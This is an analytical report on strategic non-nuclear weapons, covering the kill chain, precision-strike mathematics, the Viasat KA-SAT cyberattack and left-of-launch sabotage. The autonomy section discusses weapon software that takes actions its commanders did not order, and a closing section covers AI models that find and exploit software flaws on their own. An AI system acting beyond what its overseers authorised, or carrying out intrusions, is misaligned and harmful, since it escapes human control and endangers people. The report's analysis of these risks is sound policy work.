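# Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons and the Risk of Unintended Autonomous Action

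## What counts as a strategic non-nuclear weapon

A strategic non-nuclear weapon (SNNW) is a weapon without a nuclear warhead that can threaten a state's nuclear forces, command system or vital infrastructure, or weaken its retaliation after an attack. The category includes long-range precision missiles, drones, cyber and electronic weapons, anti-satellite weapons and missile defences. None of them approaches the destructive power of a nuclear bomb. Unlike other conventional arms, however, they may make a government doubt whether its nuclear weapons would survive, receive their orders and reach their targets.

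Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union buried missiles in silos and hid others in submarines so that no attacker could expect to destroy them all. Strategists use the term counterforce for attacks on an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. For decades a serious counterforce attack required nuclear weapons. Precision weapons, cyber operations and missile defences might achieve part of the same effect without a nuclear explosion. Some of these systems also contain software that picks targets or acts without waiting for a person, so a component might do something no commander wanted.

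### The four elements

In *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, Futter and Zala (2021) base the category on four technological developments, which they argue will shape nuclear politics as much as nuclear weapons themselves do.

The first item on the list is missile defence, which governments have pursued since the 1940s. Interceptors that destroy a warhead by colliding with it have become credible against some threats only in the past two decades or so. They do no damage on an opponent's soil, but they count as strategic because they could stop missiles that survive a first strike. A defence that can stop ten missiles is nearly useless against an arsenal of a hundred, but it may be enough if a first strike has already disabled ninety of them.

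The second element is conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces and the systems that support them. Futter and Zala include cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders (which a rocket boosts to more than five times the speed of sound before they glide to the target), new ways of tracking and attacking submarines, and anti-satellite weapons. They class anti-satellite weapons as an indirect threat because these weapons do not destroy missiles, but can destroy satellites that the leading nuclear powers depend on for early warning, communications and reconnaissance.

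The third category is cyber operations and other unconventional means. Futter and Zala worry less about hackers who cause a launch, the usual popular fear, than about intruders who block a launch order, blind an early-warning system or flood it with false attack data. Such an operation can have an effect without succeeding, because a government that suspects its weapons might not work loses some confidence in its second strike.

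The fourth element, sensing and data processing, increasingly uses AI. It supports the other elements but does no damage itself. AI can help to locate a mobile launcher, follow a submarine or steer a drone, but the missile, torpedo or drone does the damage. A cruise missile would still be a weapon without AI. Even an AI program that breaks into a network by itself fits this classification, since the intrusion is the weapon and AI is the means of conducting it. Futter and Zala described AI in 2021 as being in its infancy. That description is now out of date, but the classification still holds because it does not depend on how good the software is.

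### Three usages

Futter and Zala define these weapons by their effect on nuclear forces. Zala's Belfer Center seminar summary, *Strategic Stability and the Onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, defines them even more tightly as "conventional forces able to compromise an adversary's nuclear capabilities". Other writers prefer "advanced conventional weapons" or "strategic conventional weapons". *The Ultimate Deterrent* (Sauer, 2025) uses the second term and suggests that such weapons could one day replace nuclear arsenals altogether.

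Russian usage starts from a purpose, deterrence, and is much wider. Russia's 2014 *The Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* defines non-nuclear deterrence as "a complex of foreign policy, military and military-technical measures" for preventing aggression by non-nuclear means, so it includes diplomacy as well as cruise missiles. Non-nuclear deterrence is one half of a larger concept, "strategic deterrence". According to *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (Minic, 2025), strategic deterrence has combined nuclear, conventional and "non-military/subversive" components since the 2000s. *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence* (Akimenko, 2021) lists hardware ranging from the Iskander ballistic missile and the Kalibr naval cruise missile to air and missile defences, a laser and radio jammers. Russian writers also treat conventional precision weapons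 and shorter-range nuclear weapons as partly interchangeable. According to Akimenko's Chatham House paper, a threat to use either on a massive scale can deter a regional war.

In American usage, the term "strategic" describes an attack, whatever weapon is used. The US Defense Department's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. Reporters at Air & Space Forces Magazine understood the civilian examples to cover a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid. An official defended the change from the 2010 review as the addition of one sentence, while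 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called the effect of the new wording unprecedented.

The Biden administration dropped the list of examples. Its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", but did not specify the attacks. No later formal review has replaced that text. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", which was still forthcoming in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). "Strategic attack" has no agreed definition. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence of non-nuclear strategic threats* recommends that the five nuclear powers recognised by treaty discuss which new technologies each would try to deter with nuclear weapons.

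Three systems show how much turns on the choice.

| System | Futter and Zala | Russian "non-nuclear deterrence" | US "non-nuclear strategic attack" (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that blacks out a power grid | Marginal: a possible supplement to a strike on nuclear forces | Included by inference, among non-military measures | Included, as an attack on infrastructure |
| Kalibr cruise missile with a conventional warhead | Included if it can threaten nuclear forces or their supporting systems | Included | Depends on the target: a warning radar counts, a front-line depot probably does not |
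| Missile-defence interceptor | Included | Included, as a defensive system | Excluded when it stops a missile; included if it destroys a warning satellite |

The definitions differ most over attacks on power grids. Futter and Zala consider only military targets in a disarming attack and mention grids in a footnote, as something an attacker might hit to cause confusion. Under the 2018 American wording, a sufficiently grave attack on a grid could by itself justify considering a nuclear response. Russia's position must be partly inferred, because its official definition of strategic deterrence does not name cyber operations; Akimenko concluded that they must belong among its non-military measures. A definition confined to nuclear forces would therefore miss a class of attacks that at least one nuclear power has described as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. The American wording is too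 broad to identify these weapons, since it can include chemical and biological attacks, which analysts and treaties ordinarily treat separately. It also leaves out interceptors used for their normal purpose. This report therefore uses the broader definition of an SNNW, which covers threats to vital infrastructure as well as nuclear forces and includes defences that weaken retaliation.

### An effect, not a range

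In Cold War arms control, "strategic" referred largely to range. The US-Soviet treaties counted a land-based ballistic missile as intercontinental if it could fly more than 5,500 kilometres. For non-nuclear weapons, the term refers to consequences. The European Leadership Network says it implies "threats that endanger critical elements of a state", including its existence.

Range is a poor guide to whether a weapon is strategic. The Iskander-M's ballistic missile has an official range of up to 500 kilometres, which is short by treaty standards, but from Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic, it can reach the Polish government in Warsaw. Estimates for the land-attack Kalibr run to 2,500 kilometres. Russia has fired it at targets in Syria, which has no nuclear forces, but firing the same missile at a nuclear power's early-warning radar would be a strategic use. Malicious code can also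 be strategic, though it has no range.

Whether a weapon is strategic therefore depends on the target, what else the attacker is doing and how the victim interprets the attack, so nobody can settle the question by inspecting the weapon. Futter and Zala warn that a government could use one of these weapons for a limited purpose and its opponent could mistake the strike for something far more serious. This also complicates arms control, because negotiators can count launchers but would first have to agree which ones matter. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects that any future arms control framework will have to reconsider what counts as strategic and may have to cover the conventional weapons of states that have no nuclear ones.

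### How the category arose

Soviet officers developed much of the idea before the weapons were widely available. In the 1970s and 1980s, they wrote of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that would link sensors, an automated command post and long-range precision weapons to hit targets within minutes of finding them. American projects to strike tank columns far behind the front had alarmed them. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued in 1984 that such systems were making conventional weapons nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction.

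The 1991 Gulf War was the first large demonstration of the idea. Stealth aircraft and cruise missiles hit command centres, communications and power stations in and around Baghdad from the first night, although guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions that the US-led coalition used. The war also exposed a limit, because coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers for weeks and the US Air Force's post-war survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

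American officials drew the encouraging lesson. Futter and Zala recount that prominent US decision-makers took up "deterrence by denial" after the war. Denial aims to persuade an attacker that its attack will fail, if necessary because its missiles will be destroyed before or after launch, whereas deterrence by punishment threatens unbearable retaliation. In 1993 the strategist Brad Roberts was already proposing to combine missile defence with stealth, attack from a distance and early, precise conventional firepower.

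The 2002 US Nuclear Posture Review made this thinking official. The old triad consisted of nuclear-armed bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. The "new triad" combined nuclear and non-nuclear strike forces in one leg, with defences as the second and a responsive defence industry as the third. Supporters of non-nuclear counterforce said they had "rogue states" in mind, not Russia. Futter and Zala object that little thought went into how this distinction would hold, since weapons able to destroy a small arsenal could in principle threaten any other. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that Russia's new doctrine placed American missile defence, the US concept of rapid global strike and "strategic non-nuclear systems" near the top of its list of military risks. The same doctrine made non-nuclear deterrence a Russian policy. By 2018 Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff,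 was predicting that precision weapons would eventually allow Russia to move most of its strategic deterrence to non-nuclear means. NIPP (2021), an American defence policy institute, asked whether that was a real plan or an attempt to look reasonable.

### Crisis stability, entanglement and escalation

Both sides worry more about a crisis than about a surprise attack in peacetime. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first during a crisis. A calculation with invented figures shows how SNNW could weaken it. Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p*, waiting is worth −100*p*, so it prefers to strike only when *p* exceeds 0.6. If conventional missiles and defences raise the value of striking first to −20, that threshold falls to 0.2. The threshold also falls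 for a government whose own arsenal has become vulnerable, because being struck first would now do it more harm.

Each side can also reason about the other's reasoning. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Futter and Zala quote, described how "a modest temptation on each side to sneak in a first blow" could grow as each side anticipated the other's temptation, until it became a motive for war.

Entanglement, the sharing of bases, missiles, satellites or command links between nuclear and non-nuclear forces, makes those expectations harder to manage. The Iskander, the Kalibr and the air-launched Kinzhal can all carry either kind of warhead, and a radar operator tracking one cannot tell which it carries. An attack meant to weaken an opponent's conventional forces may also destroy a satellite or command post that the opponent's nuclear forces rely on.

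Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. It can come about in three ways, and one kind of target, a radar, can illustrate them all:

- *Deliberate escalation*: a government destroys an early-warning radar knowing that its opponent will regard this as a grave step.
- *Inadvertent escalation*: a government destroys a radar on purpose, believing that it serves only local air defence, and thereby crosses a threshold it did not foresee because the radar also watches for nuclear attack.
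- *Accidental escalation*: a missile meant for an airfield hits the radar by mistake, or an officer fires at it without authority.

### Human in, on or out of the loop

Software can contribute to any of these outcomes, depending on which decisions people have left to it. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The US Patriot air-defence system can operate with a human in or on the loop, depending on the mode its crew selects. Israel's Harpy drone operates with a human out of the loop. Once launched, it circles over an area and dives onto the radar transmitters it detects.

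These labels describe single functions better than whole weapons. A cruise missile may navigate without human input towards a target that an officer chose. An officer may also approve every strike from a list drawn up by a decision-support system, which is software that organises data, predicts events or recommends actions to a commander. The officer is then in the loop for the firing but may know little about how the system produced the list. A supervisor with only four seconds to veto an interception also has less control than "on the loop" suggests.

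An autonomous component is a part of a weapon or network that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human input. An unintended autonomous action is one that such a component takes but that its commanders did not order and would not have approved. For example, a drone might select the wrong radar to attack. A missile that falls short because its engine failed does not qualify, because no component selected that outcome. Any escalation that follows from the drone's choice is accidental. If the drone hits the radar its commanders wanted, but the opponent mistakes the strike for the start of a disarming attack, the escalation is inadvertent.

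## How long-range precision strike works

Long-range precision strike means attacking chosen targets deep in an opponent's territory with guided missiles or drones. Before launch, people using sensors must find a target, establish exactly where it is and decide what to fire at it. After impact, they must check the damage. Military planners call this sequence the kill chain, and the standard American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force. In 1996 he predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves".

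### The kill chain, step by step

The time available depends on the target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, which staff normally plan three or four days ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear unexpectedly and may have to be finished in minutes. A refinery suits deliberate targeting because it stays in place. A missile launcher on a lorry is much harder to strike because it can move, and each step of the chain can fail against it.

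The find step starts with a commander's priorities and a plan for where satellites, aircraft and other sensors should look. Analysts then sort through the sensor data, increasingly with AI, to find possible targets, such as a large vehicle on a forest road. They will miss the vehicle if it stays under cover or crosses open ground only when no sensor is overhead.

To fix the target, analysts turn more sensors on the vehicle until they have identified it and located it precisely enough to strike. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. A good decoy can defeat them, and so can ambiguity about a real vehicle. Under American doctrine, they should determine whose vehicle it is, what type it is and, where possible, what it is about to do. They might establish the owner and type of an Iskander launcher and still not know whether its missile is nuclear.

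Tracking keeps that confirmed position current. If the launcher enters a tunnel and the sensors lose it, staff must fix its position again and may have to find it again first. A sensor that is following one launcher is unavailable to look for others.

In the step that doctrine calls "target", staff choose the effect they want, match a weapon to it, estimate civilian harm, check the no-strike list and the law of war, and obtain approval. This step can take longer than any other, and approval may have to come from a very senior level. For Dark Eagle, the US Army's new hypersonic missile, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) names US Strategic Command, which also commands American nuclear forces, as the authority.

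The engage step turns approval into an order, which the weapon's operator has to receive and understand before firing. Jamming, a malfunction or an interceptor can end the attack during this step. In the final step, assess, sensors observe the site again and staff compare the result with what they wanted, though they can mistake a burning decoy for a destroyed target. They then recommend another attack if necessary.

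If each of the first five steps worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed only 59% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. Staff can save time by running steps in parallel, and a weapon with its own sensor can merge several of them. The radar-hunting Harpy, for example, carries out the steps from find to engage by itself.

### Missiles and drones compared

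Most long-range strikes use one of four kinds of weapon. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies low to its target. A ballistic missile fires its rocket for a few minutes and then coasts along an arc, mostly above the atmosphere. A boost-glide weapon also launches on a rocket, which releases a glider that manoeuvres inside the atmosphere. A one-way attack drone is a cheap, slow aircraft that crashes into its target. The best-known drone of this kind is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds in large numbers.

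The table compares them over 1,000 kilometres. Its prices for ballistic and boost-glide missiles come from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (2023), which estimated the cost of 300 missiles of each type, including 20 years of upkeep. The cruise missile price, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, is for the JASSM-ER, a stealthy American missile. The flight times are calculated from typical speeds. The accuracy figures and the drone price are rough public estimates.

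| Weapon | Time to fly 1,000 km | Warning for the defender | Usual miss distance | Price each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way drone | 5 to 6 hours with a propeller, 2 to 3 with a jet | Often hours, if sensors pick it up early | Metres to tens of metres, more under jamming | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Subsonic cruise missile | A little over an hour | Possibly only minutes | A few metres | About $1.4 million |
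| Ballistic missile | About 10 minutes | Minutes, from launch | Metres to tens of metres in modern types, hundreds in old ones | About $45 million with upkeep (intermediate range, manoeuvring warhead) |
| Boost-glide weapon | About 10 minutes | Minutes, but with the target uncertain | No reliable public figure | About $60 million with upkeep |

Warning time depends on how defenders detect a weapon as well as on how long it flies. Infrared satellites can detect the hot plume of a rocket booster almost at once. A cruise missile has no such plume and flies below the horizon of most radars. A radar on a 10-metre mast cannot detect a missile flying at 50 metres until it is about 42 kilometres away, and at 900 kilometres an hour the missile covers that distance in less than three minutes. A cruise missile may therefore give a town less warning than a ballistic missile would, even if it flies for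 an hour.

"Hypersonic" is a slightly misleading name for boost-glide weapons because a glider travels no faster than a ballistic warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Its advantage is that it can change course. The defender learns of the launch but cannot predict the glider's path or target, which makes it harder to direct interceptors.

The value of that advantage depends on the opponent's defences. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that gliders would probably survive no better than ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads unless the opponent had highly effective long-range interceptors, which no potential adversary of the United States had deployed. The United States does have long-range interceptors, so gliders are more useful to Russia and China than to the Pentagon. The budget office thought gliders would be useful to American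 forces mainly against targets that are both well defended and extremely time-sensitive.

They have also been hard to build, mostly because of heat that can reach 3,000°F (about 1,650°C). Dark Eagle, which has a range of about 2,800 kilometres, failed in flight tests in 2021 and 2022. Crews called off two more tests in 2023 before the first complete success in June 2024. Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* reports that a US general declared the first battery "fully fielded" in November 2026, three years late.

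Cheap drones are launched in large numbers so that some get through. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight newsletter, 2026) counted 6,421 Russian long-range drones launched at Ukraine in November 2026, of which Ukrainian forces brought down 82%. More than 1,100 were not brought down, though some of those will have been decoys or will have crashed. About 44% of the drones had jet engines, which makes them harder to stop. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukrainian General Staff figures for one week that month, when Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet drones and neutralised 91% of the others. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes Ukraine's main innovation in response, small interceptor drones that hunt the large ones.

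The United States is seeking cheaper long-range weapons for the same reason. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon calls for cheaper long-range strike weapons* that in July 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for long-range weapons costing less than $250,000 each and ready to demonstrate within three months. The Air Force wants cruise missiles cheap enough to buy by the thousand, according to *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (Scanlon, 2026). In December Lockheed Martin announced a version of its JASSM cruise missile that could cost up to 50% less. Trevithick (2026), in *Half-Price JASSM Cruise Missile That Can Be Ground-Launched Unveiled*, links such projects to the munitions that American forces used up in the war with Iran.

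Defenders of expensive missiles argue that the price per target matters more than the price per missile. The Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) gives an example in which about 30% of hypersonic weapons succeed, because there are almost no effective defences against them. The argument is sound in principle, but it favours hypersonic weapons only if cheaper missiles fail very often. The budget office estimated that buying a missile like Dark Eagle would cost $41 million, without upkeep, and the Army expected its first eight to cost more. With a 30% success rate, each success would cost about $137 million. A $1.4 million cruise missile would cost more per success only if about 99 in 100 failed. If the Army gets its hypersonic missiles at a tenth of the price, as its then chief of staff described in 2025, that threshold falls to about 90%, which is conceivable against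 strong defences. The calculation leaves out the ships and aircraft that must come closer to fire slower, shorter-range missiles, and the targets that would be gone before a cruise missile arrived.

### Accuracy and the chance of a kill

Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. Suppose that shots scatter equally in every direction and that the errors along each axis follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance of landing within a distance *r* is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting this to one half at *r* = CEP gives a CEP of about 1.18σ, and substituting back gives the single-shot formula:

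P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Here P is the chance that one weapon destroys the target, and R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the warhead destroys that kind of target. With a CEP of 5 metres and a lethal radius of 5 metres, P is 50%. If the lethal radius is 10 metres, the ratio of R to CEP is 2, its square is 4, and P is 1 − 1/16, or about 94%.

Improving accuracy is a more efficient way to raise P than adding explosive power. Halving the CEP has the same effect as doubling the lethal radius, but blast radius grows only with the cube root of the charge, so doubling it takes about eight times as much explosive. An old ballistic missile with a CEP of 500 metres would have about a 0.03% chance of destroying its target with a conventional warhead whose lethal radius is 10 metres, and a 94% chance with a nuclear warhead whose lethal radius is one kilometre. At a CEP of 5 metres, the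 conventional warhead would also have a 94% chance. Precision therefore allows conventional weapons to take over some tasks that once required nuclear ones. For the same reason, American gliders, which carry no nuclear warheads, may need to be more accurate than Russian and Chinese ones.

The formula assumes the weapon arrives. If only 18% of drones get past the defences, a 94% chance of a kill on arrival becomes 17% per drone launched, and the attacker needs to launch 13 for a 90% chance of at least one kill. The formula also assumes the aim point is right. If the coordinates are 50 metres out, all 13 drones will probably miss, however precise they are.

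### Targets that move

The aim point for a mobile launcher goes out of date as soon as sensors stop tracking it. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be up to 40 kilometres from its last known position after 60 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. After 10 minutes, the circle covers about 140 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. The real search area is smaller, since roads, rivers and hills limit where the launcher can go. If the crew parks under trees, the launcher travels less far but is harder to detect.

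A faster missile alone does not solve this. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a hypersonic missile takes 15 to 30 minutes to fly thousands of kilometres. In that time, the circle grows to between roughly 300 and 1,250 square kilometres. The minutes that staff spend on identification and approval before launch add to the delay.

An update in flight helps far more. If a satellite or drone sends the missile a new position two minutes before impact, the launcher must be within an area of less than 6 square kilometres. A sensor in the missile's nose might search that much ground by itself. The attacker then depends on the satellite or drone's sensor to keep tracking the launcher and on the radio link to the missile, and a defender can attack both. If the link fails, the missile can fly to the old coordinates, or its onboard software can look for the launcher without help.

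### Autonomy inside the weapon

Most onboard autonomy began as a navigation aid. A missile's gyroscopes and accelerometers measure its motion, but small errors build up over a long flight. Satellite navigation such as GPS corrects these errors, but its signals are faint, so a jammer can drown them out or a transmitter on the ground can imitate them.

Designers therefore give weapons other ways to determine their position. In terrain matching, a radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground below, and a computer compares this profile with a stored elevation map. In image matching, a camera photographs the ground, and software finds where the picture best matches stored satellite images. The missile then corrects for any difference between that position and where it should be. Both methods date from the Cold War. They work poorly over water or flat desert, and image matching can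 also fail when snow or bomb damage has changed the scene.

Close to the target, recognition software can take over guidance. It compares an image from a camera or radar in the weapon's nose with a stored model of the target, or runs the image through a classifier trained on many examples. It then steers the weapon towards a particular point, such as one tower in a refinery. This corrects wrong coordinates as well as navigation error, because the weapon now measures its position relative to the object itself. The software may also choose which object to hit at this stage.

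Retargeting in flight can involve much or little autonomy. A person may choose a new target and send its coordinates over a data link, or planners may load a ranked list before launch and let the software move down it if the first target is no longer there. Munitions can also share what their sensors detect and divide the targets among themselves, so that they do not all attack the same vehicle. In December 2020 the US Air Force tested this kind of cooperation with two small bombs under a programme called Golden Horde. The bombs exchanged data and picked their targets by preset rules, but because of a software-loading error the new locations did not reach their navigation systems, and they hit a fail-safe point instead.

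Few performance figures for such software are public, and the most prominent comes from a company that makes it. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, said in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. Readers would need to know how many launches that figure covers, what counted as a hit, and how the same munitions performed without the software to judge it. They would also need to know what happened in the failures, since a munition that misses might land in an empty field or select a bus as its target.

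### Strategic effects without nuclear targets

A campaign with these weapons can seriously damage a state without attacking its nuclear forces. *The strategic-level effects of long-range strike weapons*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, identifies four ways of doing so. Counter-population attacks aim to break civilian morale, directly or by cutting off power and heat. Strategic interdiction targets war industry, fuel and transport so that less equipment reaches the front. Counter-leadership attacks target political and military leaders or their communications. Counterforce, which the article extends to conventional forces, aims to disarm or paralyse an opponent's military.

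Long-range strike strategies have an uneven record. Scholars broadly agree that attacks on populations have rarely worked and have often hardened resistance. Interdiction has a stronger record but takes time. Allied bombing, for example, badly weakened German war production in the Second World War. Attacks on leaders had limited success in the wars of the 1990s. Conventional counterforce could work fastest, but cruise and ballistic missiles are too expensive to destroy an army vehicle by vehicle. The alternative is to paralyse the army by hitting a few critical sensors and command posts, but the article cites no case where this has worked.

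Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries are the clearest current example of interdiction. In November 2026, its drones attacked 15 refineries, reaching as far as Perm, near the Urals and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine (Zoria, *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November*, 2026). *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (Meduza, 2026) cites two industry sources who told Reuters that daily refining had fallen by 45% since late October, from more than 700,000 tonnes to about 400,000. Russia's peacetime capacity was about 930,000 tonnes a day. Some regions brought back limits on petrol sales.

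The estimates come from unnamed sources and cover only a few weeks, too short a period to show how much of the loss will last. Refineries can be repaired, and Ukraine has had to strike almost daily with growing numbers of drones. Even so, a fall of that size in a nuclear power's fuel production is a strategic effect under any definition that includes vital infrastructure. Refineries are the easiest kind of target for the kill chain because they appear on public maps, cannot move, and have distillation towers fragile enough for a small warhead to damage. Nuclear-capable bombers, which Ukraine attacked in Operation Spider Web in June 2025, raise different problems, and mobile missile launchers are even harder to strike.

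Russia has mounted the larger campaign against civilians. Owl Insight found that most Russian night attacks in November 2026 hit energy, transport and other critical or public infrastructure. These attacks combine interdiction with pressure on the population. Ukraine has kept fighting through several winters of them, as the historical record suggests it would. Neither campaign has ended the war, and Russia has so far responded to the damage to its refineries with more conventional strikes, not nuclear ones.

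## Attacks on networks, satellites, signals and public information

Every step of the kill chain depends on information, so one side can attack that information instead of the missile. Information disruption means attacking the data, networks, signals, satellites or public information that an opponent relies on to see, decide and command. Its four main forms differ in how long the damage lasts and how easily the victim can identify the attacker.

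| Form | Point of attack | Typical effect | How long it lasts | How hard it is to attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | Computers and their software | Lost, stolen or altered data, or equipment that stops working | Hours to months, depending on backups and spares | Hard: often weeks or months of investigation |
| Jamming and spoofing | Radio receivers | No signal, or a false one | As long as the transmitter is on and the receiver is within reach | Easier: a strong transmitter reveals its location, though not its purpose |
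| Attack on a satellite | The spacecraft, its ground stations or its radio links | Lost images, warning or communications | Seconds for a dazzling laser, permanent for a collision | Easy for a missile, hard for most other methods |
| False content | The beliefs of leaders, troops or the public | Wrong beliefs and wasted time | Often hours until someone exposes a fake, longer for people who miss the correction | Hard: anyone can post it, and others spread it |

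### Cyber operations and the Viasat attack

In a typical cyber operation, intruders gain access to a network, explore it until they reach the machines they are targeting, and then steal data, destroy it or give the equipment harmful commands. This last step can take only minutes after months of preparation. Intruders can also lose their access through a routine software update, even if the defender never knew they were there.

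One of the best-documented wartime cases is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite network through which the American company Viasat sold broadband in Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) puts the start at about 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, around the time Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The SIPRI paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) mistakenly dates both the attack and the invasion to 22 February.

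During the attack, modems inside Ukraine flooded the network with traffic, making it hard for other modems to stay online. Meanwhile, intruders who had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device reached the part of the network that technicians used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. In the 45 minutes after about 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network.

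The attack did not damage the satellite. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine, which Russia was invading, and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. The affected modems were all on one consumer section of the network that served many countries. No public evidence shows whether the attackers intended the damage outside Ukraine or merely accepted it.

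Engineers largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days, but customers waited longer to get back online. A factory reset could revive a modem, but replacing it was often quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by 30 March.

The military effect is less certain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) records a loss of military communications at the start of the war. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of a huge loss, but later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup.

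Attribution took much longer than the attack. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists the US National Security Agency, the French cybersecurity agency and Ukrainian intelligence among the investigators. The European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, almost eleven weeks after the attack, and the Council on Foreign Relations names Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Governments may privately know more, and sooner, but in a fast crisis they might have to respond before they are sure. They also have no agreed threshold for a response. Wan points out that states have not settled when a cyber operation counts as a use of force, and that a series of small incidents could eventually cross a line that none of them crossed alone.

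### "Left of launch" operations

Military planners use the phrase "left of launch" for operations that stop a missile before it is launched, the period to the left of the launch on a timeline. Such operations might corrupt the missile's software, supply faulty parts or interfere with the launch order. Some planners also include bombing the launcher. These operations are attractive because one success might disable many missiles, whereas an interceptor can destroy only one, and only after launch.

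The best-known suspected case involves North Korea. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme. Most of North Korea's later tests of its Musudan missile failed. Sabotage may have contributed, but new missiles often fail without it, and public evidence does not show whether it caused any of these failures. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles later in 2017. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is firmer evidence that software can sabotage a weapons programme, but its operators were not trying to stop a missile in the minutes before launch.

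Secrecy limits how well these operations can deter. A threat to block an attack deters only if the opponent knows about it and believes it. But a left-of-launch operation relies on a flaw that the opponent has not found. Describing the flaw would let the opponent fix it, and the opponent may dismiss a vaguer threat as a bluff.

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in 2017 that this secrecy could make war more likely. Suppose one government believes it can disable eight of its rival's ten missiles, while the rival, unaware of this, counts on all ten. Each side then has a reason to stand firm in a crisis, because each thinks it is in the stronger position. The rival can observe missile-defence batteries and take them into account, but it cannot adjust to an intrusion it has not detected.

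The attacker may also be wrong about its own advantage. Ten interceptors that each work independently 70% of the time will stop, on average, seven out of ten missiles. But a cyber operation with a 70% chance of success against software that all ten missiles share will stop either all of them or none, so there is a 30% chance that it stops none. The attacker cannot rehearse the operation on the real missiles without risking discovery.

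### What AI adds to cyber operations

A shortage of skilled people has long limited cyber operations. AI models can now search software for flaws, write code that exploits them and carry out many steps of an intrusion, so a state needs fewer experts for each operation and can run more operations at once. Less capable attackers can also attempt operations that were once beyond them.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company planned to release the model widely but at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "critical" described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry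 out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction.

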